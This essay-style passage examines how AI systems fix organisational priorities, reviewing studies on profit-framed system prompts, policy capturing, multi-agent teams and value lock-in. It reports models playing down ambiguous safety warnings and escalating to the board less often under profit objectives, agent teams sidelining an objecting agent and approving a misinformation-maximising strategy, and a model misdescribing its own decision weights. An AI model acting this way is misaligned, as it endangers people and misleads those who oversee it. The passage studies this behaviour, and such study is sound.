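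A single score for every complaint makes it harder to leave trade-offs unstated. In *“Explaining” machine learning reveals policy challenges*, Coyle and Weller (2020) argue that because users have to specify what a machine learning system optimises, policymakers who use one have to be clearer about their objectives, and therefore about their values. They argue that this may expose previously implicit trade-offs, and suggest that the public may have to debate the weights given to competing objectives.

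Coyle expects this to be uncomfortable. In her Brookings essay *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, she writes that compromises "work by politely ignoring inconvenient contradictions". A government can agree on criteria for emergency business loans without deciding whether it cares more about saving jobs or getting its money back. To automate the lending decisions, it has to pick one aim or give each a weight.

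Coyle's main example is the algorithm that produced British school grades when the pandemic prevented exams. It gave most weight to matching each school's past grades, which helped to prevent grade inflation but penalised the best pupils at schools with poor records. It excluded small classes because they provided too little data, so affluent private schools with small classes escaped the downgrading. After a few days of uproar, the government dropped the results and used teachers' predictions. The government had not said publicly beforehand that it wanted to prevent grade inflation, and Coyle thinks statisticians might have warned of the consequences if it had.

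This example supports only part of the argument. The algorithm needed a precise objective, but the government was still not open about it. CarCorp's staff likewise arrived at an exact figure of 500 without discussing whose interests it served. Machine learning requires somebody to be precise, but that person may not notice the trade-off, or may notice it and not tell anyone.

It isn't obvious that organisations should always disclose their trade-offs, but doing so seems worth the arguments it may cause when the people who lose out have no other way to find out. If the complaints desk announces its figure of £4,000, the sales and customer care teams may start an argument they can't settle, when both had been doing useful work under a vague policy. But if the policy stays vague, the pensioner can't object to a ranking she doesn't know exists, and she isn't at the meeting where the sales team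 gets its way.

### Vague instructions to language models

Language models seem to let organisations leave their priorities vague again. The complaints desk could replace its formula with an instruction to "deal with the most important complaints first, balancing commercial needs with care for vulnerable customers". The sales team and the customer care team could both readily agree to that. Standing instructions like these, which the model receives with every case, are called a system prompt. *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models* (Kaltenpoth and Müller, 2025) describes prompting as a common way for organisations to adapt a model without training it further.

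The model still has to put one complaint ahead of the other. Over a thousand cases, its choices will imply some relative weighting of revenue and vulnerability, or an inconsistent mixture of several. So in practice the model settles a conflict that the organisation's written goals leave open. Clerks do this too, but different clerks favour different goals, and a supervisor can ask them about their choices.

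A model's priorities depend partly on how the vendor trained it. Kaltenpoth and Müller compare an organisation choosing a model to someone buying a used car whose faults they can't see. They recommend checking standard tests and the vendor's documentation. Both checks are sensible, but neither is likely to show how a model weighs a pensioner's phone line against a corporate invoice.

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested how ordinary business language affects the way language models judge ambiguous warnings. Eight models acted as a financial operations assistant at a fictional manufacturer of cleaning products, reporting to the finance chief and the board. In each trial, a model read one document containing an ambiguous warning. The warnings included a rise in workplace accidents from one to two to four over three quarters, a concentration of near misses on the night shift, and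 a bathroom cleaner's eye-irritation score on the border between two hazard categories. Each document also contained a reassuring interpretation from one of the company's own experts.

The system prompts differed only in one paragraph, which the baseline prompt left out. The "abstract" prompt made maximising profitability the primary objective and told the model not to escalate routine variation or miss material risks. The "balanced" prompt also listed the costs of escalating too much and too little. No prompt told the models to play down risks. Each combination of prompt, document and model was run 50 times, for 3,600 trials in total.

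| Prompt | Change in risk-dismissing judgements | Trials in which the model recommended telling the board |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | – | 74.4% |
| Abstract profit objective | +6.8 percentage points | 60.5% |
| Balanced profit objective | +5.4 percentage points | 66.0% |

A panel of three language models classified the judgements by majority vote. One of the three, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the eight models tested. In a check on 100 responses, the panel agreed with two human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

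The models noticed the warnings, since their written reasoning acknowledged the risk in over 99% of trials under every prompt, but they reasoned differently about money. Under the abstract prompt, the share of trials that used financial reasons to support escalation fell from 56.0% to 46.1%, and the share that used them to dismiss the risk rose from 24.2% to 36.1%. The models also rated the same facts as less severe, which So takes to mean that the objective changes how a model represents the danger as well as what it recommends. But the severity question didn't distinguish harm to people from harm to the business, as So acknowledges, so some of the drop in ratings may come from models rating a different kind of harm.

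These averages combine very different results from individual models. Under the abstract prompt, risk-dismissing judgements rose by 20.7 percentage points for OpenAI's o4-mini, by more than 15 for Grok 3 Mini and by about 12 for DeepSeek R1. ERNIE 4.5 and Seed 1.6 changed mainly under the balanced prompt. Qwen3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 barely changed under either. A company could therefore change its safety policy by switching vendors, even if it kept the same prompt.

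A separate study by So, with 3,240 trials across four models, removed the sentence about escalation and varied only the objective. Telling the models to maximise profit increased risk-dismissing judgements by 8.3 percentage points, and asking for "sound business judgment" increased them by 7.2. Naming both profit and safety in the objective increased them by 6.4 points, just short of statistical significance. A safety objective made no detectable difference (+0.6 points).

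The null result for safety does not establish an alignment failure. So argues that it does, because models that were simply following instructions would have responded to the safety objective as well. But the models may already have been giving safety priority, in which case an instruction to do so would add nothing, while an instruction to put profit first could change their behaviour. It is also unclear how often they should have told the board. The accident report put the company's threshold for involving the board at five incidents, and there had been four, but the system prompt also asked for escalation of trends that suggested a systemic risk. A model that did not alert the board could have been following one company rule at the expense of another. The experiment still shows that a phrase most executives would consider a formality can act as a configured priority.

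All eight models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and the size of the effect may differ in newer models. In a preliminary test, setting o4-mini to reason at greater length reduced the effect from about 20 percentage points to 3, so newer models that reason more may be less susceptible. The effect also disappeared when the danger was unambiguous. But a replication in five other industries found an average increase of 12 percentage points, though only two of the five increases were statistically significant on their own. A company can run a similar test on its current model. Repeating the main experiment would cost about $123.

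### Inferring a model's priorities from its decisions

A company can also use a model's decisions to estimate how much weight the model in effect gives to each feature of a case. A decision-maker's weights make up its decision policy, and policy capturing is a method for estimating them. A researcher collects many decisions, records the features of each case, and fits a statistical model that predicts the decisions from the features. The fitted coefficients estimate the weights without relying on the decision-maker's own account of them. Psychologists have long used the method to study experts, and it can be applied in the same way to a court, a bank or a language model.

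Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, used it to compare language models with organisations. (This is Niklas Weller, whereas Coyle's co-author is Adrian Weller.) They treated each set of weights as a vector, a list of numbers with a direction, and measured how closely the two directions matched:

similarity = (*b*₁ · *b*₂) / (|*b*₁| |*b*₂|)

Here *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the weights of the organisation and the model. The top line multiplies matching weights and adds up the results, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. A result of 1 means the organisation and the model weigh the features in the same proportions, 0 means their weights are unrelated, and −1 means they are exactly opposed. A high similarity does not guarantee agreement about a particular case. The complaints desk's two sets of weights have a similarity of 0.32 / 0.36, or about 0.89, but they put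 the corporate customer and the pensioner in opposite orders.

The court study used 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights about the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, coded each case for 45 features, such as delay and access to a lawyer. Ten models then decided the cases. Their similarity to the court ranged from −0.211 for GPT-5.4-nano to +0.844 for GPT-5.4-mini, and neither price nor performance on general tests explained the differences. Models with higher similarity also reached the court's verdict more often. The top result is less certain because GPT-5.4-mini may have had an advantage on cases it had coded itself.

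Weller and Barkett then told the models the court's policy, describing each feature as a strong, moderate or weak indicator based on its weight in past decisions. Similarity rose for eight of the ten models, but the gain was statistically significant for only three. GPT-5.4-nano gained 0.906 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 0.682, while models that already matched the court had little room to improve. In another condition, the researchers showed each model how its weights differed from the court's and asked it to correct itself. This helped Claude Haiku 4.5 but reduced Grok 4.1 Fast's similarity by 0.346, so feedback can worsen a policy that was working.

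The models did much worse in the credit study, which used a German dataset of 1,000 consumer credit cases that Weller and Barkett treat as a record of a lender's decisions. On a balanced set of 600 cases, the similarity of five models to the lender ranged from −0.25 to +0.06, and they agreed with its decisions only 44% to 54% of the time, which is about chance. Their approval rates differed widely despite their similar accuracy. DeepSeek-v3.2 approved 5.5% of applicants, while GPT-5.4-mini approved 68%. Stating the lender's policy raised similarity a little for every model, but never above 0.21.

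The models followed the stated policy only in part. Their average weight on the applicant's current account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, and their weights on the length and size of the loan also moved towards the lender's. The lender had also given weight to foreign-worker status and to a feature combining sex and marital status. The weight on foreign-worker status nonetheless fell for four of the five models and rose for none, and the average weight on the combined feature stayed about the same.

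This might be good news, since a lender today should not want a model to copy old discrimination. It might also mean the models are bad at adopting a policy they are given, and Weller and Barkett can't yet separate these explanations. The selective pattern supports the first explanation, but models that perform no better than chance are weak evidence for either. The instruction "follow our past practice" is ambiguous when that practice is partly discriminatory, and these models interpreted it in their own way.

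A model's account of how it weighs different factors is not a reliable guide to its decisions. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but after the researchers stated the lender's policy, that factor's weight in the model's decisions was only 0.03.

Policy capturing can detect only the features that researchers code, and this version assumes that they add up as they do in the complaints formula. Most of the models were newer than So's, though Claude Haiku 4.5 appeared in both studies. Many were small or cheap versions, and two organisations are too few to show which result is typical. The scores will date quickly, but the method can still be used on newer models because it needs only their decisions, not access to their internal workings.

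### Dividing the work among agents

When several agents share a task, the way they divide it can also set priorities. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents built on the same model. Ten of the 12 tasks asked for a consultancy proposal, in scenarios based on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised. The other two asked for software. One program had to recommend news articles that would attract many views, and false stories attracted more. The other had to choose which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

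With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, teams of agents scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than single agents. For the proposals, "ethics" meant following principles adapted from Anthropic's published guidelines for its models. For the software, it meant recommending fewer false stories or missing fewer cases of sepsis. Single agents refused more of the consultancy tasks, but this explained only about 22% of the gap in ethics. Human raters who did not know which system had written each proposal also gave the teams lower marks, averaging 0.38 against 0.72 for single agents.

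The transcripts suggest two reasons. When a manager agent divided up the work, agents with narrow jobs such as financial projections contributed without considering ethics, while agents with broader roles raised concerns. When an agent did object, others ignored its emails and then stopped including it. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation, and the reviewing agent approved it despite having written a more balanced algorithm itself.

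The firms Cyert and March describe also divide their goals among departments, but a human customer care team has a budget, a manager and some ability to obstruct decisions, while the AI agents that objected had only email. Adding more agents may not help, because the team's size and structure made little difference across 90 variations.

The choice of model made much more difference. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the gap in ethics between teams and single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1, shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 on the consultancy tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 on the sepsis task. Both GPT models that Shen and colleagues tested, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, showed no consistent gap. These results therefore don't show that teams of agents are generally less ethical, and models released since then may have narrowed the gap further. On the news task, however, Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams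 more cautious by the same amount, so the gap between them stayed at 0.142.

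## Whether deployed AI freezes an organisation's values

The manager of the complaints desk could raise the weight on vulnerability from 0.2 to 0.4 in under a minute, and rewriting an instruction to an agent takes little longer. So people who think that AI freezes an organisation's values have to explain why anyone would leave an unwanted priority in place. They usually answer that rotas, bonuses, contracts and habits develop around the setting, and that these are much harder to change than the setting itself.

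### What lock-in means

Value lock-in is a state in which a priority persists because revising it has become very hard, whether or not people still endorse it. From outside, it can look like stability, commitment or inertia. Suppose a call centre's software has for ten years rewarded calls of under seven minutes. If managers and staff would choose that target again today, the priority is merely stable. If the company wrote the target into a long client contract so that it would be hard to change, the persistence is intended, and the company has made a commitment. Such commitments can be good, as when a hospital makes a safety rule hard to weaken. Inertia is the general sluggishness of organisations that have built reliable routines. It slows most changes but doesn't necessarily get worse over time.

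Under lock-in, changing course becomes harder without anyone having planned it. Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009), in *Organizational Path Dependence*, explain how this can happen in three phases. At first an organisation has many options, though its history and culture already narrow them somewhat. Then a decision sets off a self-reinforcing process, in which each repetition of a pattern makes the next one more attractive. People can still change course, but it gets harder. In the last phase the pattern is more or less fixed, and even newcomers adopt it.

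Four mechanisms can drive the middle phase, and the call centre's software could set off all of them. Coordination effects arise because a rule becomes more useful as more people follow it. Once the rota and the back office's work are planned around seven-minute calls, a team that talks for longer causes trouble for everyone else. Complementarity effects arise when practices are worth more together than apart, as when the company buys a bonus scheme and training scripts that fit the score. Learning effects arise as staff get better at brisk calls through practice and have fewer chances to get better at long ones. Finally, people often prefer what they expect others to prefer, which Sydow and colleagues call adaptive expectations. An ambitious supervisor may defend the target because she assumes that her bosses believe in it.

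Their own examples predate the current wave of AI. Newspaper companies, for instance, kept to well-practised rules for producing a printed paper and so failed to exploit the internet. Sydow and colleagues compare lock-in in organisations to a corridor, within which practice can still vary while the underlying pattern stays the same. The call centre, for example, might try five styles of coaching without anyone asking whether short calls are good.

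A lock-in may do no harm for years. The later article *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2020) distinguishes it from a "rationality shift", a change in circumstances that turns an advantage into a disadvantage. This might happen to the call centre when customers start settling simple questions on its website and phone only about difficult ones. Staff would then need longer calls, and the company would discover that it is hard to allow them.

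The theory needs some adjustment to fit values. Sydow and colleagues treat a locked-in pattern as at least potentially inefficient, and note that judging inefficiency requires a standard of comparison. For a value, the natural standard is what the people responsible would choose now. But a lock-in can lie in people's beliefs and norms as well as in their resources, so it may have changed what they would choose. In that case, a survey showing that everyone supports the seven-minute target would not establish whether the target is stable or locked in.

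The popular version of the claim also differs from path dependence in how the pattern begins. It says that AI preserves the priorities it arrived with. Sydow and colleagues would call that imprinting, in which the pattern exists from the start and persists. In path dependence, nobody can tell at the start which pattern will prevail. An AI system can plainly imprint a priority, since a formula keeps applying the same weights until somebody edits it. It is harder to show that the organisation gradually loses the ability to edit the formula.

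### The argument in premises

Set out in full, the case for freezing goes roughly as follows:

1. Setting up an AI system fixes a ranking of aims.
2. Work, data and skills adapt to that ranking.
3. Staff lose the discretion to depart from it, and they have fewer occasions to object.
4. The system learns from behaviour that it has helped to shape.
5. So revising the ranking becomes very costly, or stops occurring to anyone.

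Each premise is true of some systems, but the conclusion follows only if several of them hold in the same place and the costs keep growing.

The first premise is less secure for language models than for older software, because a company may not be able to keep a ranking fixed even if it wants to. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, analysed a year of conversations from a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models, and in that year the site used three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and three of GPT-4. A new model can shift a company's priorities even if the company's instructions stay the same, which is a problem, but nearly the opposite of lock-in. Replacing the model doesn't change the company's own targets and instructions, so the objection is strongest against priorities that come from the vendor's training.

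The second premise has decent support from research on enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, large packages that run activities such as finance, purchasing and stock control from shared data. *Learning to Implement Enterprise Systems* (Robey, Ross and Boudreau, 2002) compared 13 industrial firms that had installed such packages. All of them had to overcome knowledge barriers in configuring the software and in adopting the new ways of working that came with it. A firm that has been through all this learning once has a reason to avoid repeating it.

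However, switching costs alone do not lock an organisation in. Sydow and colleagues argue more generally that if past investment were enough for path dependence, every organisation would be path dependent in everything it had ever spent money on. AI may even reduce switching costs. A retailer that wants its clerks to be more generous with late refunds has to retrain all of them and check that their habits have changed. If an AI agent handles the refunds, the retailer has to rewrite one set of instructions and test the results.

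### From officials to system designers

The classic evidence that automation removes discretion predates most machine learning at work. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traced how the Netherlands automated student grants and traffic fines.

Dutch officials once had great freedom in awarding student grants. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were getting on. They could also award a girl less than a boy because she was able to sew her own clothes. The head of the department occasionally saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for his own education.

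Officials began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. But printing standard letters required standard categories of decision, which led to standard assessments, and these made it possible to standardise the information officials collected. By the early 1980s officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. A 1986 law set out the assessment in great detail, and from then on employees typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student formally objected.

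Dutch traffic fines changed more suddenly. Until 1990 a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let him off with a warning, and a prosecutor could take the circumstances into account. Then the Netherlands moved these offences from criminal to administrative law and introduced a large information system at the same time. Cameras recorded most speeding, and a central agency sent out the fines without anyone judging the case. Previously, a driver who proved that a traffic sign had been missing might have got a lower fine. Afterwards the law did not permit this, and the agency was not equipped to do it. Anyone who wanted the exception back would have had to change both the law and the agency. A priority can become harder to revise in this way when two institutions fit each other.

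Bovens and Zouridis think that discretion moved from the old officials to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who decided how to define vague terms and turn laws into decision trees. These people had at least as much influence as the officials had, and fewer citizens knew who they were. When designers turned the rules on students' travel expenses into an algorithm, an administrative court rejected their interpretation.

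Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to large agencies that process thousands of cases under legal rules, and leave open whether the same would happen in teaching, nursing or policing. They expect automation to be easiest where the law says "if this, then that", and harder where it lists interests for an official to weigh. Such weighing now seems easier to automate, because a language model can at least attempt it, as the retailer's agent does when it considers whether a hospital stay is exceptional.

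The Dutch history supports the third premise but gives much less support to the conclusion. The grants agency became so absorbed in processing forms that it lost sight of the students, who complained in large numbers. Around 1996 it began another reorganisation, partly to serve them better. The agency that collected fines at first left its telephone number off penalty notices because it did not want to hear from the public, but it later realised that it should be easier to reach. Both agencies changed a priority even though they had taken discretion away from most of their staff. At the grants agency, much of the pressure to change came from people outside, who could still complain after officials had lost their discretion.

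Some of the lost discretion is also hard to regret, because officials had used it to decide that girls needed less money. The old arrangement had settled priorities too, and nobody could have changed them by editing a file, because they were spread across many officials' habits.

### Staff who work round the software

Staff often find other uses for software that managers intend to control how they work. In *Enacting Integrated Information Technology*, Boudreau and Robey (2005) studied a large government agency that had installed an ERP system as part of a plan to transform itself. At first, employees avoided the system as much as they could. Later, influenced by project leaders, colleagues and a few expert users, they learned to use it by improvising, and they worked around its constraints in unintended ways. Boudreau and Robey conclude that people can resist and reinvent even tightly integrated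 software.

This is a good reply to the claim that software settles what people do, but a weaker reply to the argument about lock-in, because a workaround can help to preserve a bad priority. Suppose a call-centre worker is still helping a confused customer six and a half minutes into a call. She hangs up and rings him straight back, so the system records two short calls. She has put the customer first, but she has also given her manager data suggesting that the target causes no problems. If she had let the call run to 15 minutes and complained about her score, the manager might have had to think about the target.

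Kallinikos, in *Deconstructing Information Packages*, gives another reason not to overestimate workarounds. He argues that ERP packages are built on the assumption that human action consists of following procedures and that organisations are long series of transactions. On this view, the worker has escaped the time limit but not the larger assumption, because she can look after the customer only by turning her care into a second transaction. The two positions are compatible, since staff may have a lot of freedom in how they use a system but very little influence over what it records as work.

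When AI gives advice, people often keep formal discretion. Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and Janssen (2025), in *AI-augmented government transformation*, discuss the fear of "algorithmic digital cages", in which algorithms come to control civil servants and the legal and technical systems around them. But they also cite research by Selten and colleagues, who found that public servants follow an AI system's suggestion only when it fits what they already consider the best option. An algorithm has little control over officials who ignore its advice whenever they disagree. This habit still has a conservative effect, because advice that officials accept only when they already agree with it cannot correct an outdated priority.

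### When a system learns from its own effects

AI differs most from a rulebook or an ERP package on the fourth premise, though something similar can happen without computers. Sydow and colleagues retell an account by the management theorist Douglas McGregor, in which managers who believe that employees shirk whenever they can impose strict controls. The employees become passive in response, and the managers take this as proof. A model trained on these employees' records would reproduce the managers' belief, with accurate data to support it. Likewise, if a retailer refuses every refund claim that its model rates as probably dishonest, it may never find out how many of those customers were telling the truth.

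Many systems don't learn in this way. A fixed formula doesn't learn from its results, and a company can leave a model unchanged for years. The premise applies only where somebody feeds the results back into the system. There, small effects can build up, and Qiu and colleagues model mathematically when this becomes dangerous.

In the model, a group tries to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the average cost of repairing a certain fault. Every member keeps taking new but imprecise measurements. In each round, the AI also sees each person's current estimate, and each person sees the AI's. Everyone then combines these estimates with their own measurements, giving more weight to estimates that come with more confidence, which here means precision (the reciprocal of the variance). They also discount one another's confidence by a numerical factor called trust. A trust of 1 means taking the other's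 stated confidence at face value, 0.1 means counting it for a tenth, and 0 means ignoring it.

Let λ₁ be the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI. If the group has *N* members, one of which is the AI, confidence changes from one round to the next like this:

AI's new confidence = confidence from its own measurements + (*N* − 1) × λ₁ × each person's confidence

Each person's new confidence = confidence from their own measurements + λ₂ × the AI's confidence

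People in the model make one mistake, which is to treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence when it already contains their own earlier views. So the group counts the same evidence repeatedly. Each time a piece of evidence passes from the AI to the staff and back, its weight is multiplied by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth in the long run if this product is 1 or less, and becomes locked into a false belief if it is greater than 1.

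For an AI system and 50 staff, *N* − 1 is 50:

| AI's trust in each person (λ₁) | Each person's trust in the AI (λ₂) | 50 × λ₁ × λ₂ | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | The group reaches the truth |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 | The group locks in on a false belief |
| 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.3 | The group reaches the truth |

In the first row, a piece of evidence comes back with half its original weight on the first trip, then a quarter, then an eighth. Its total weight never exceeds twice the original, so new measurements eventually outweigh it. In the second row, the weight grows by half on each trip, and after ten trips it is about 58 times the original. New measurements come in at a steady rate, so they can't outweigh it, and the group's final belief depends mostly on the first few measurements.

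The staff in the second row are not gullible, since they count the AI's confidence for less than a third of its stated value. The difference comes from the size of the group, which is 50. With trust at 0.1 in both directions, a group of 50 is safe and a group of 150 is not. Qiu and colleagues add that people tend to trust each source less as a group grows, so large organisations do not automatically cross the threshold.

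The third row shows that the result depends heavily on how the AI combines people's views. When it gives each of 50 people a trust of 0.1, together they count as much as five fully trusted people. If it instead gives each of them a trust of 1/50, together they count as one fully trusted person, and the product is λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI's estimate more than their own.

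Here "false" means not exactly right. Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold the group has no chance of settling on the true value, but they do not prove that it will be far off. If the early measurements were good, the error might be too small to matter. The group would be in more trouble if the true value later changed, because new measurements would barely affect what it believed.

### Simulations and chat logs

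Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. A small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played 100 people with opinions on a contested question, such as whether population decline would be good for future generations. It also played an authority they consulted. The authority formed its view by summarising theirs, but they believed it was an expert. On all four questions tested, opinions began far apart and converged near one end of the scale. On the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the group's average opinion rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9 after 200 rounds, on a scale from 0 to 1.

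The simulation shows that the loop can produce extreme agreement, more than the mathematics predicts. But the experimenters told the simulated people to consult the authority, told them how much to trust it, and gave them no new evidence. One model also played every part, so some of the agreement may come from its own leanings. Neither the simulation nor the mathematical model allows for human staff arguing with each other.

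In a more demanding test, Qiu and colleagues used real conversations to measure the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. Variety fell over the year with GPT-4, as they had predicted, but rose with GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then looked for sudden changes in the trend on the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model, theorising that each version had learned from more recent human writing. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could examine, though results on other measures were less consistent for the last one. Among the most active 1% of users, new versions were associated with less variety in all six analyses, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

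This is some evidence that new versions of a chatbot affect what its users write about, but it is far weaker evidence of lock-in. People who write about fewer subjects have not necessarily changed their minds about any of them, and Qiu and colleagues say they are not yet certain why the drops occurred. The users were also members of the public with no shared employer. To learn whether the loop operates inside a company, researchers would have to follow one that retrains its model on its employees' work.

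### Does the model carry over to values?

A repair has an average cost, and a group can be wrong about it. It is much less clear that there is a true answer to how much a customer's vulnerability should count against £10,000 of revenue. If there is no true answer, a group cannot lock in a false one, and the theorem as stated does not apply.

One response is that there are moral truths, and that people's reactions to particular cases are imprecise measurements of them. The model would then apply directly if people's errors were independent, but colleagues who had the same training and work under the same bonus scheme probably make similar mistakes. The company would also have to settle the long-standing philosophical dispute over whether moral truths exist before it could diagnose its software.

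It seems better to let the unknown quantity stand for something more modest, the priority that staff would settle on after hearing each other's reasons. Staff can be wrong about what that priority is. A team might adopt the AI's ranking because each member thinks it reflects what the others want, when it actually reflects an early guess that came back to them with more and more apparent support. This reading fits organisations well, but it assumes that staff would settle on one priority. Sales and customer care staff disagree partly because they have different jobs, so more information would not necessarily bring them to agree.

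Half of the result holds even if there is no true answer, because the equations for confidence don't depend on the truth. Above the threshold, old views gain weight faster than new considerations arrive, so an argument that would have changed the group's mind in the first month has almost no effect in the fifth year. This is close to what people fear when they say that AI freezes values. The model can show how a group stops responding to reasons, but not whether the group settled on the right values.

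### Learning from a shared code

Organisations had feedback loops of this kind long before they had AI. New recruits learn how things are done from the organisation, and the organisation learns from its members. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, built a simple model of this process. He thought that organisations tend to exploit what they already know and neglect exploring alternatives, because the rewards of exploration are more distant and less certain.

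In March's model, reality consists of 30 yes-or-no facts, each represented by 1 or −1. Fifty members start with random beliefs about each fact, which may be 1, −1 or 0 for no opinion. The organisational code, which is the received wisdom stored in procedures and norms, starts at 0 on every fact. In each period, members learn from the code: on each fact where the code is 1 or −1 and a member's belief differs, the member switches to match the code with probability *p*₁.

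The code learns too, but only from members whose beliefs are more accurate overall than its own. If most of them disagree with it on some point, it changes with probability

1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*k*

where *k* is the number of these better-informed members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. With *p*₂ at 0.5, and four who disagree against one who agrees, *k* is 3 and the code has an 87.5% chance of changing.

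Members and code always end up with identical beliefs, some of which may be false. March ran the model 80 times for each setting and found that organisations ended up knowing more when their members learned slowly. A fast learner gains at first, since the code is usually more accurate than she is. But the code can improve only by learning from people who disagree with it, and fast learners soon stop disagreeing. The best results came from a code that learned fast and members who learned slowly. A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed, with the slow learners contributing most of the improvement even though the fast ones got most of the benefit.

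March then gave each fact about reality a 2% chance of reversing in every period. If nobody left the organisation, its knowledge rose for a while and then declined until the code was no better than chance. Once everyone agreed, nothing in the organisation could alter the code. When each member had a 10% chance per period of being replaced by a naive newcomer, the organisation kept a moderate level of knowledge indefinitely. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they were occasionally right where the code was wrong.

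An AI assistant that has learned from a company's past work, and that staff consult many times a day, looks rather like March's code. It probably speeds up members' learning, because a recruit who once needed a year to absorb how things are done can now ask the assistant. If so, March's model predicts that the company will do better in the short run and worse later, unless something else keeps its staff different from one another. The loss of discretion also matters here because officials who can depart from the rules provide information about whether the rules are any good, a reason Bovens and Zouridis do not discuss.

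March warns that turnover helps much less if an organisation recruits people who already share its beliefs. A company might do this by screening applicants with a model of its current successful employees. March's organisational code also learns only from members who are more accurate about reality. A call-centre model retrained on the staff with the best scores would instead learn from people who already do what it rewards.

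### Adding machines that learn

Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues (2021), in *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning*, simulated organisations in which machine learning systems contribute knowledge alongside people. Their results are more encouraging than one would expect from a simple reading of March. Machine learning reduced the need for people to explore new ideas. People's adjustments to the systems mostly helped, though under some conditions they helped less or did harm. In unstable environments, relying on what the systems had learned could help an organisation keep up, if it had invested heavily in setting them up and coordinated them well with people.

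A follow-up study, *The Impact of Human-Artificial Intelligence Partnerships on Organizational Learning* (Hendriks, Sturm and colleagues, 2023), simulated several ways for people and AI assistants to learn from each other. The simulated organisations performed best when people and AI influenced each other equally. Sturm's doctoral thesis, *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance* (2023), reports a real case that points in the same direction, in which a group of financial traders worked with a machine learning system that also traded. The traders and the system learned from each other and did better together than either did alone.

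Mutual learning is the best arrangement in these studies but causes lock-in in Qiu and colleagues' model. Much of the difference is probably that the traders had a check from outside the loop. If they and the system reinforced each other's errors, they lost money. March's code also has a check, since it learns only from members who are closer to the truth. In Qiu's model, the new measurements are supposed to provide this check, but they are too weak above the threshold.

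A company seldom has a check on its values as clear as a trading loss. People affected by a priority can provide one by complaining or leaving, but only if the company hears about it and doesn't treat it as noise. The finding that machines reduce the need for human exploration also looks less welcome for values. A system that searches for new ways to keep calls short is exploring, in March's sense, but its results will never include the idea that some calls should be long. If staff explore less because the machine does it for them, there may be nobody to suggest that idea.

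### When shared learning narrows variety

The latest model, from September 2026, suggests that learning from a common source need not make firms alike. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) simulates 100 firms over 400 rounds. Each firm makes 48 yes-or-no decisions about how it operates, and the decisions interact, so a practice that helps one firm may hurt another. A firm first tries to improve by changing one decision at a time. When no single change helps, it may learn from others.

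Almirall and Tucci varied where ideas came from and how firms used them. In one arrangement, a firm copied the most successful rival it could see. In another, it chose from a shared list of practices common to several leading firms, after working out how each would fit its own operations. Copying the best rival reduced the population's diversity by 0.140 on their index, while choosing from the list reduced it by only 0.060. Because both the source and the method differed, we can't tell from this comparison how much of the benefit came from the list and how much from the firms' own judgement. But performance fell when every firm had to adopt a common practice without assessing it first, which suggests that judgement mattered.

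Halfway through, they changed which combinations of decisions worked well. Where firms had become very similar and run out of improvements, a complete change usually helped the best of them find something new. Where firms were diverse, it did more harm because it made useful shared knowledge out of date, but the diverse industries still finished ahead in every case. Even after a complete change, fewer than one in twelve shared practices lost their support among leading firms, although the differences in how well the practices suited a given firm had shrunk by more than 40%.

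The model is about firms and business practices, and Almirall and Tucci say that generative AI illustrates their argument but does not test it. Still, the model makes the fourth premise more precise. Whether a shared system narrows an organisation's range of priorities may depend on whether people adopt its output directly or first compare several options against their own circumstances. Given the result on popularity, managers who ask whether staff still follow the seven-minute target will probably find that they do, but will learn very little about whether the target still makes sense.

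### Costly, or unthinkable

The fifth step of the argument treats two different problems as one. People may want to change a priority but lack the resources to do it, or they may have the resources but never consider changing it.

How hard it is to change a priority depends on which mechanism holds it in place. Where the main difficulty is coordination, people will switch if they are confident that everyone else will, so a manager can help by announcing a date and sticking to it. Learning effects are harder to overcome. Sydow and colleagues note that a new way of working has to compete with one that people have practised for years, and may need a costly subsidy until it catches up. The call centre would have to accept some clumsy long calls while staff relearned how to conduct them. Managers can order such a change, which nobody can do in an open market, but Sydow and colleagues doubt that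 an order is usually enough.

When nobody considers a change, the organisation needs a point of view that the pattern has not shaped. Sydow and colleagues point out that people who have truly lost the power to choose cannot choose to get it back, so they propose bringing in an external perspective and examining what keeps the pattern going. Students and a court supplied such a perspective in the Dutch cases, as newcomers do in March's model.

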